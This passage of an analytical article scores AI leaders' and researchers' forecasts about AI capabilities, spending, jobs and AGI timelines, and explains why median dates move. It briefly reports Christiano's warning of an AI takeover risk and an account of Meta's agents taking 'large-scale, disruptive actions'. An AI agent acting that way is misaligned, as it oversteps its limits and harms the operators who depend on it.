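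| Shulman, same interview | Training runs could reach $100 billion | None | Not known to have happened | Unscoreable |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Spending on the largest models will rise about a hundredfold | None | Perhaps tenfold by November 2024 | Unscoreable |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Models will cost a few billion dollars in 2025 and may pass $10 billion in 2026 | December 2025; December 2026 | Companies seldom publish the cost | Unscoreable |
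| Amodei, same interview | Companies will build $100 billion clusters | December 2027 | Deadline not reached | Open |
| Amodei, same interview | Clusters will be able to run millions of copies of a model | November 2027 | Deadline not reached | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A training cluster of 1 gigawatt | December 2026 | Epoch AI expected several sites of that size | Open, probably a hit |
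| Aschenbrenner, same interview | Clusters of 10 and then 100 gigawatts | 2028; 2030 | Long waits for turbines | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, same interview | $1 trillion of total AI investment | December 2027 | Roughly $500 billion planned by three companies for 2026 | Probably a hit as a running total; open for a single year |
| Aschenbrenner, same interview | AI revenue of $100 billion, "maybe" | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026, annualized | Unscoreable as worded, but right about the pace |
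| Besiroglu, April 2025 | 40% chance that OpenAI reaches $100 billion in revenue | None | Not known to have happened | Unscoreable |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, same interview | AI will be able to do all remote work | About 2045 (Erdil); about 2040 (Besiroglu) | Far off | Open |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, same interview | 30% yearly growth once AI can replace workers | None | The condition hasn't been met | Unscoreable |
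| Amodei, May 2025 and later | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Call centre employment down 5.3% from its peak | Unscoreable as worded; the period is still open |

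## Human-level AI by a stated year, and how the stated years moved

Many of the forecasts about growth and jobs depended on AGI arriving first. Some guests gave a year by which they expected AI to have an ability they described, while others gave a median year.

We can't judge a forecaster from one median date, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens by then. We can still learn something from how the median changes over the years.

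### An hour's conversation

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei defined the threshold by conversation alone: someone talks to the model for an hour or so and finds it "basically like a generally well educated human". He said this "could happen in two or three years", meaning between August 2025 and August 2026, unless companies or governments slowed down for safety reasons. Strictly, the forecast can't be scored, because he said only that this "could" happen. But Patel had asked for an estimate and later held him to it, so it is worth checking whether AI met the threshold.

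Patel compared the threshold to a Turing test for an educated person. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

Two cognitive scientists ran the test in this form and reported a pass in March 2025, 19 months after Amodei spoke, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes the design in detail. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge had two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI, and five minutes to decide which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.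 They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they could usually spot a weak machine.

GPT-4.5 and Llama did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told simply to seem human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama won 38%.

Earlier studies used an easier version, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, cites one in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but real people 67% of the time.

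Because five minutes is much shorter than an hour, Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new online participants. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Only Llama's results can be compared fairly across the two lengths. Among online participants, its share fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute ones. If going from 15 minutes to an hour lowered its share by about as much again, it would win slightly under half its games. That is a guess from two data points about a 2024 model, and newer models might do better.

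A bigger problem is that the test doesn't measure education. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". GPT-4.5 won by seeming young and casual, while Amodei's model had to seem well educated. Judges questioned their partners' knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They were unusually accurate when they identified the human as the partner who didn't know something any AI should know, so a model could fail the test by showing too much knowledge and still fit Amodei's description.

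In February 2026, six months before the later deadline, Patel said, "You were right." He still felt "unsatisfied", because he had expected a system that could talk this well to automate large parts of office work.

Amodei had warned him in 2023 that such a model might not change AI research or the economy much. He argued that a model that beats the average person at every task is of little use to a lab that needs to speed up its thousand best experts, and that companies take a long time to fit a new tool into their work, even when it could do the job in principle. Such a model probably did arrive on time, and Amodei's warning was also right.

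### "2026 or 2027"

In November 2024, Amodei gave Fridman a date of 2026 or 2027 for a far more capable system, with a mild delay most likely. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei reached the date by extending the recent rise in the models' abilities, a method he called "totally unscientific". Models had gone from high-school level to undergraduate level in a year, and were starting to reach PhD level the year after. He named several things that could break the pattern, including a shortage of data and a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips.

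Amodei and Anthropic also put the forecast in writing, with varying confidence. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, written before the interview, Amodei said such AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company's blog post about that submission said "we expect" such AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed that forecast to the essay.

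Ryan Greenblatt collected these versions in the autumn of 2025 and tried to make the forecast testable, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the following:

- Advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would.
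- Do nearly all the remote research work at any given company or laboratory, in most scientific fields.
- Do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

He also worked out what should happen first. He compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that it ended in March 2027, and read off the milestones for 2026. These are his guesses at what Anthropic's view implied, and the company never endorsed them.

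| Date | Milestone on Greenblatt's schedule | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Anthropic's research staff estimated about four times the output, though the company thinks the true figure was lower |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks; engineers work almost three times as fast | In July, models often completed METR tasks of 12 to 24 hours |
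| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take many months; engineers work five times as fast | In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | In October, 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Deadline not reached |

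Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours at the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons on real work inside AI companies were about half as long. He also doubted that powerful AI would follow within months of automating engineering. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on computing power and ideas. He thought the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI could be one to four years.

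For December 2026 he expected roughly what the schedule had for March, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take nearly a day. Progress beat this forecast on METR's measure. If the July horizon of 12 to 24 hours kept doubling every four months, it reached about 29 to 57 hours by early December, or roughly two to four working days when halved for company work. On OpenAI's measure, AI fell short of even the day-long tasks he expected. Both measures put AI far behind the schedule, which had it handling months of work by September. Anthropic's forecast is still open but will almost certainly prove wrong.

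The strongest evidence that the system Amodei described has arrived is in mathematics. He said it would be able to prove unsolved theorems, and models did this hundreds of times in 2026. But the rest of his description is much broader, and he told Patel in February 2026 that a "country of geniuses" didn't exist yet and that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

He then offered a new hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years. He put the chance of its arriving within ten years at 90%, and later in the conversation at 95 to 99%. He split the remaining 10% evenly between disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and trouble with tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Patel also got him to apply the one-to-three-year guess to video editing. By then, Patel should have no preference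 between a human editor who has worked for him for six months and an AI that has done the same. This is a far better test than "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", because one person can carry it out and report the result.

### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk has given some of the boldest dates. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Musk also expected all AI together to exceed all humans in five years. The first forecast was wrong, since the best models still struggled at the end of 2025 with errands that most adults can manage. Musk later promised superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure". Less than four weeks remain, and the promise is very unlikely to come true because agents still fail at ordinary office work.

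In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in about five years, according to RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). Ingham's (2026) headline, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, omits "the sum of all" and changes "might" to "will". Omitting "the sum of all" makes Musk seem much more cautious than when he expected AI to surpass any single person's intelligence by 2025.

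On 31 August he posted on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports that in September he predicted AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Marcus accuses him of quietly moving the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on both occasions and got no reply.

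### The medians

The table lists each speaker's median, or the nearest thing to one, with the ability it refers to.

| Speaker | Date and setting | What the AI must be able to do | Median | Earlier or later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | October 2023, to Patel | The kinds of thinking people ordinarily do | 2028 | Later kept 2028 for "minimal AGI", with full AGI three to six years after it |
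| Christiano | October 2023, to Patel | Build a Dyson sphere | After 2040 as first stated; before 2040 once he added up his own guesses | November 2026: "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years |
| Schulman | May 2024, to Patel | Replace him at his job | May 2029 | – |
| Chollet | June 2024, to Patel | Learn new skills efficiently, not just display practised ones | None given | – |
| Erdil | April 2025, to Patel | Everything people do remotely | About 2045 | – |
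| Besiroglu | April 2025, to Patel | The same | About 2040 | – |
| Hassabis | July 2025, to Fridman | Match the range of human mental abilities | 2030 | January 2025: three to five years away |
| Kokotajlo | September 2025, to Rodriguez | AGI | 2029 | About 2027 when he and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027* |
| Greenblatt | Autumn 2025, in writing | Anthropic's "powerful AI" or better | By late 2035 | Said that faster progress than he expected in 2026 would bring it forward |
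| Amodei | February 2026, to Patel | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | By February 2029 | November 2024: 2026 or 2027, probably with a mild delay |

Differences in definition explain only some of the spread in dates. Erdil's and Hassabis's thresholds are fairly close, since most mental work can be done remotely, yet their dates are 15 years apart. Legg's and Christiano's definitions differed more than their expectations did. In 2023, Christiano thought models had roughly even odds of having the necessary intelligence within about four years, which is close to Legg's 2028.

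In his latest statement, Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as reported in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He gave no median or percentage, and people who study catastrophes may call a 20% risk high. A takeover also might not require AI that can build a Dyson sphere. Even so, in 2023 he gave only a 15% chance that such AI would exist by 2030, and the new warning covers the period to November 2029. A takeover would require AI that is both capable and hostile, so his estimate for capable AI must be higher than his estimate for a takeover. His timeline has almost certainly shortened, but there isn't enough information to tell by how much.

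Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked at Open Philanthropy, shortened her timeline in written forecasts before the interviews began. In a 2020 report, she put her median for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution at about 2050. In August 2022, she moved it to about 2040.

### Why medians move

A forecaster's median year for human-level AI can move later even if the forecaster has learned only that it hasn't arrived yet. A later date doesn't necessarily mean the first one was wrong, though people often treat it as an admission of that. How far the median moves depends on how the forecaster spread the probability over the years.

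Suppose a forecaster gives the event the same chance, h, in every year that it hasn't yet happened. Then

Years until the median = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − h)

If a forecaster gives human-level AI a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is ten years away. After four years without it, the median is still ten years away, so the date has moved from year 10 to year 14 even though the forecaster hasn't changed any assumptions.

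A second forecaster is sure that the event will happen within 20 years and spreads the probability evenly over them. This median is also in year 10. After four uneventful years, 16 years remain, and half of 16 is 8, so the median moves to year 12. In general,

Median date = (N + s) ÷ 2

where N is the length of the whole period and s is the number of uneventful years so far. The median date moves half a year later for every year of waiting, and the wait gets shorter.

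The median moves much further for someone whose forecast relies on one method succeeding soon. Suppose a third forecaster puts a 60% chance on human-level AI arriving in the next three years, because the current method might be enough, and spreads the other 40% evenly over the following 40 years.

| How the forecaster spreads the probability | Median at the start | Median after four uneventful years | Wait remaining |
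|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year (6.7%) | Year 10 | Year 14 | 10 years |
| Evenly over 20 years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 8 years |
| 60% in the first three years, the rest over the next 40 | Year 2.5 | Year 23.5 | 19.5 years |

Speakers seldom say how their probability is spread across the years, so listeners can't tell exactly how far a median should have moved. But in all three cases waiting pushes the date later, so a date that stays put or moves earlier means the forecaster has seen evidence of faster progress than they expected. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in two years, which took a great deal of evidence. Legg's stayed at 2028 for about two years. If he had spread his probability evenly over the ten years from October 2023, two uneventful years would have moved his median about a year later. By keeping it at 2028, he implied that progress had gone slightly better than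 he expected.

By contrast, the Metaculus forecast moved 28 months later over 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. A constant yearly chance would explain 12 of those months. The rest reflects either disappointing news or a crowd that, like the third forecaster, had put a lot of probability on the next few years. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2029 is similar. He left OpenAI in 2024, so if he and his co-authors began writing after that, the two-year change took at most 21 months.

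### Do company heads always say "two to three years"?

Critics of AI companies say the companies' leaders always predict AGI in two or three years, which is soon enough to attract investors but too far away for anyone to check. They usually cite Amodei, who said "two or three years" in August 2023 and gave the same range in January 2025. His defenders answer that he was talking about different things.

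| Date | Threshold | Amodei's estimate | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems well educated through an hour's talk | Two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| November 2024 | Nobel-level in most fields, working alone for weeks | Extending the curve | 2026 or 2027, probably with a mild delay |
| January 2025 | AGI or close to it | Two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
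| February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | One to two years, maybe one to three | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 |

The defenders are right about the first row. Sounding educated for an hour is a much lower threshold than doing the work of a Nobel Prize winner, and Amodei explained the difference at the time. But in the same 2023 interview he said he suspected that the higher thresholds would "all come within a few years". If he meant a few years from then, powerful AI has stayed about the same number of years away in his estimates since 2023, which weakens the defence. He may instead have meant a few years from one another, and "a few" is too vague to settle the question.

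The last two rows are a fairer test, because the thresholds are close and the statements are 13 months apart. If Amodei's estimate in February 2026 was one to two years, his range moved by only one month, which is consistent with having a fixed date in mind. If it was one to three years, the far end moved by 13 months, as much time as had passed between the statements. He gave both versions in one sentence, so we can't tell from the record whether his forecast slipped.

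Musk's record fits the charge better. In April 2024 he expected AI to exceed all humans together in five years, and in July 2026 he again gave about five years, so the date moved back 27 months in 27 months. If Marcus is right that Musk's two forecasts of AI that beats individual people are essentially the same, that date moved almost as fast, from 20 months away in April 2024 to 16 months away in August 2026. Hassabis's record doesn't fit the charge at all, because he gave even odds for 2030, five years after he spoke.

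A date that keeps its distance isn't proof of bad faith, because a constant yearly chance produces exactly this pattern. Amodei's numbers from February 2026 happen to match one closely. Even odds within three years imply a yearly chance of about 21%, and over ten years that adds up to

1 − 0.5^(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.90

which is the 90% he gave Patel. If those numbers describe what he believes, and he learns nothing else, he should still be saying "within three years" in 2028.

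He would be less believable by then. If a forecaster always puts the median 2.5 years away and is right about the odds, the chance that nothing has happened is 50% after 2.5 years, 25% after five and about 6% after ten. A forecaster who has given the same answer for ten years has either been very unlucky or overestimated the yearly chance all along. Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI go back only about two years, and even a sound forecaster who kept the median 2.5 years away would more often than not see no powerful AI in that period. It is too early to use the repetition against him, but the milestones Greenblatt derived already count against the 2027 date.

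### The verdicts

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model could seem like a generally well-educated human for an hour | August 2026 | Models passed 5- and 15-minute Turing tests with a persona; Patel said he was right | Unscoreable as worded, but probably came true on time |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 on a straight line, probably with a mild delay | December 2027, plus an unstated delay | Not reached; far behind Greenblatt's schedule | Open |
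| Anthropic, March 2025 (in writing, for comparison) | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | June 2027, on Greenblatt's generous reading | As above | Open, almost certainly a miss |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Even odds of a "country of geniuses", including an AI video editor as good as a human one | February 2029 | Not reached | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human | December 2025 | Models still failed at ordinary errands | Miss |
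| Musk, same occasion | All AI together will probably exceed all humans | April 2029 | No agreed way to measure it | Unscoreable |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence "for sure" | December 2026 | Agents still fail at ordinary office work | Open, almost certainly a miss |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence | July 2031 | No agreed way to measure it | Unscoreable |
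| Musk, August 2026 (a post, for comparison) | AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level | December 2027 | Not reached | Open |
| Legg, October 2023 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Not reached | Open |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | 50% chance of AGI | 2030 | Not reached | Open |
| Kokotajlo, September 2025 | Median for AGI | 2029 | Not reached | Open |

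## Whose near-term claims came closer

Only 12 of the 55 spoken claims covered so far have reached their deadline and received a verdict, so very few can yet be used to compare the speakers. The total of 55 excludes the written and on-stage claims listed for comparison and counts Amodei's two SWE-bench deadlines as one claim.

| Kind of claim | Short timelines | Long timelines | Neither, or no AGI date given |
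|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 1 late | 1 miss | 1 hit |
| Mathematics | – | – | 1 miss |
| Share of code | 1 miss | – | 1 hit |
| Reliability of agents | 4 hits, 1 miss | – | – |
| Money, computing power and jobs | – | – | – |
| Human-level AI | 1 miss | – | – |
| **All settled claims** | **4 hits, 1 late, 3 misses** | **1 miss** | **2 hits, 1 miss** |
| Still open | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Unscoreable | 13 | 2 | 6 |

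Three of the open claims have already come true, fully or partly: Aschenbrenner's on self-correction, Tao's on research papers and Schmidt's on mathematicians. They don't count toward the hit rate until their deadlines pass.

Some of the entries are judgement calls. Two of the hits and one of the misses are only probable. Schulman counts as a short-timeline speaker because he gave a median of exactly five years. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code counts as a miss if "code" means all software, which is the natural reading.

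Four of the eight short-timeline claims come from a single interview with Douglas and Bricken. Even if the eight were a random sample, four hits out of eight would fit a true hit rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The long-timeline speakers mostly named distant dates or gave arguments without dates, so only one of their claims has been settled, Chollet's about ARC-AGI. One claim is almost no evidence of how often such speakers are right.

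### Late on one side, too slow on the other?

A popular view is that people with short timelines were right about what AI would do but expected it somewhat too soon, while people with long timelines underestimated the technology but predicted jobs and growth more accurately.

The settled claims fit the first half in one respect. The short-timeline speakers' four failed forecasts all overestimated the pace of progress, while the two by other speakers, Chollet and Tao, underestimated it. But only two of the four were "late but near". Models passed 90% on SWE-bench five months after Amodei's deadline, and AI's share of code has kept rising toward the figure he predicted. The other two, flight booking and Musk's AI that is smarter than any human, can't yet be called near. The same speakers' forecasts about coding agents weren't late.

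On the long-timeline side, Karpathy also predicted much slower progress in coding agents than occurred, although his overall claim is still open. The clearest exception is Besiroglu, who expected AGI around 2040 but bet that AI would soon write first-rate mathematics papers. His opponent conceded the bet. OpenAI is an exception in the other direction. In 2025, as quoted by Taylor, the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its model then solved hundreds of open problems in 2026.

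The tally includes no settled claims about jobs or growth, so the second half of the pattern rests on looser evidence. The economy has not changed much, as Erdil and Besiroglu would have expected at this stage, but so would most other people. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Amodei warned in 2023 that an impressive model might not change the economy much. The long-timeline speakers still look better than the people who promised mass replacement of office workers within months.

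Companies' experience mostly supports them too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents, some of which had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". It also links to a report of a Stanford study in which entry-level employment fell by 19% in fields affected by AI. That is evidence against an undisturbed job market, though the fall could have several causes.

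Revenue fits the pattern worst. It is the most direct sign that customers find AI useful, and it grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Aschenbrenner, who had a short timeline, predicted its growth well.

### Forecasting panels and surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, has much larger samples than the interviews. It repeatedly puts the same questions to the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2026 Todd compared their answers, and the statements of company heads, with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company heads had been slightly too optimistic, and listeners should have assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18.

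That is a lateness factor of 1 to 3. Amodei's SWE-bench forecast, at 1.4, falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the test is easy to pass. Musk allowed 20 months for an AI smarter than any one human, so under Todd's rule he has until April 2029.

The panel's numbers are more informative:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average in all three groups. Models reached 53% by the end of 2025.
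- Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It got there in April.
- Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

Todd scored some of these forecasts before their deadlines, which may exaggerate how much the panel underestimated progress. For example, a forecast of $90 billion in revenue for December 2026 was plainly too low once revenue passed $100 billion in July, but nobody can call Todd's own median of $225 billion too high until the year ends. Scoring in October could therefore identify many underestimates but few overestimates. This can't explain the larger gaps, such as the one on LiveCodeBench Pro.

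An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy similarly found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash rewards had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

The 2025 AI Digest survey gave a more favorable result. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, since 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI and most of those had five years or less. They were also unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

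| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
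| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the median benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Forecasters missed OSWorld by more percentage points than SWE-bench, but in odds the two errors are nearly the same size, a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. The SWE-bench forecast was too high and the OSWorld forecast too low. The largest error in odds was on Cybench, a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters went by how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

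The other large error was in revenue. It came partly from the survey, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The more aggressive forecasters expected revenue to triple. If they had started from the true total of about $6.4 billion, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Three of these questions resolved, all as yes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each question.

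Whether forecasters anticipated the progress on FrontierMath depends on which group you look at. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's volunteers expected 40% by the end of that year. In August, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the expert panel.

### How fast *AI 2027* has come true

*AI 2027* made so many dated predictions that its authors can grade its speed as well as its hits and misses. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a pace:

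Pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about 0.33 times the predicted pace (2 ÷ 6). Its annualized revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

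In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so to keep those from dominating, the group averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power and then across them. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The choice of forecast to compare against also mattered. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best actual score was 74.5%.

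In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure. The two estimates cover different predictions, so the increase does not show that progress sped up. The August version dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench.

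The authors graded their own scenario and had some discretion in how they did it. Even so, progress at around three-quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. The slower pace doesn't show that the authors were too optimistic, because Alexander had called it an 80th-percentile fast scenario and so expected reality to be slower.

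### Lists of bold predictions

At the end of 2025, Taylor reached a conclusion that seems opposite to Todd's. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that she evaluated, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the only underestimate was Taylor's own prediction about a word puzzle. Among the overestimates, one person expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%.

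The exact deadline can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because AI Digest's survey also covered the end of 2025, and its median forecasts were mostly close or too low. The difference in samples explains more, because a panel records everyone's answers to the same question, including unremarkable ones, while Taylor's list includes only predictions people chose to announce. Her list therefore has the selection bias she warned about.

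AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows the same effect more clearly, because the site deliberately logs "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

Todd and Taylor also used different kinds of questions. Todd mostly compared forecast numbers with measured ones, so a score of 53% beats a forecast of 23% even if the model is still unreliable. Many of Taylor's entries describe a finished achievement, such as replacing workers or matching any human, and partial progress doesn't count, so AI can fail all of these even if it beats every forecast on Todd's list.

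The results also depend on the scoring date. Taylor had listed other predictions under 2026, and their results so far are more mixed. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, they could do so about half the time. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque expected AI to be better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen by 2026, a prediction that is almost certain to fail.

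Sceptics make loud predictions too. Ed Zitron hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and writes a newsletter about the failings of the AI industry. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the posts behind them, and removed any predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could test. Luu found Zitron wrong on "roughly everything".

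In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose 22% in 2025. He thought Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more of his predictions. He didn't believe that Cursor, the AI code editor company, could sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst "no later than Q2 2026".

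Luu was stricter about which claims to count than Zitron's critics on Reddit. One of them had listed a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left the claim out because it was close to a tautology. He admits that his review almost certainly contains errors, and the people he reviewed did not all answer the same questions, as they would on a panel.

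Zitron's record can't represent all sceptics. Heer (2026) complains in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that Zitron fills the role of AI sceptic in popular media when far more qualified critics are available. The prediction that Taylor marked correct was Marcus's about 2025, a modest claim with a clear threshold.

### The same claims on three dates

The effect of the scoring date is easiest to see by holding the claims fixed. The speakers had made all 12 of the settled claims by June 2025. Using the one-year deadline for SWE-bench, a grader would have scored them like this:

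| Claim | End of October 2025 | End of January 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% on SWE-bench | Open | Miss | Late |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | Open | Miss | Miss |
| Schulman: whole coding projects | Open | Open, already true | Hit |
| Douglas and Bricken: a junior engineer's day | Open | Open | Hit |
| Douglas: three photo effects | Open | Open | Probably a hit |
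| Douglas: flight booking solved | Open | Open | Probably a miss |
| Douglas: no trusted tax agent yet | Open | Open | Hit |
| Zuckerberg: most code for Llama agents | Open | Open | Probably a hit |
| Chollet: no 80% on ARC-AGI-1 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Knoop: no contest winner in 2024 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Tao: AI not ready for the 2025 Olympiad | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| **Hits among settled short-timeline claims** | **0 of 1** | **0 of 3** | **4 of 8** |

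Amodei's claim about code was the only short-timeline claim settled by October 2025, and it was badly wrong. That September, Mowshowitz called it "definitively false" in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of production code.

That month FutureSearch (2025) also reviewed the first six months of *AI 2027* alongside Karpathy's doubts about agents. The company had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, but expected superhuman coding AI to take about three times as long as the other contributors did. Its caution looked justified at the time, but Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within two months.

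By the end of January 2026, the short-timeline speakers' record looked worse still, with none of three forecasts correct, although programmers were by then handing whole projects to AI. The bold forecasts with short deadlines had failed, and the more moderate ones weren't due until May. The record has since recovered to four out of eight, partly because models improved and partly because the bolder forecasts came due first.

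If every model had stopped improving in December 2025, the table would have looked much the same in January, but the forecasts due in May would have been less likely to come true. Readers can't tell from a single scorecard whether a speaker is usually wrong or just had their riskiest claim come due first.

### Why this says little about the date of AGI

The AI Digest survey gives a reason to be cautious about using people's accuracy on 2025 and 2026 to decide whom to trust about 2030. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later expectations did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

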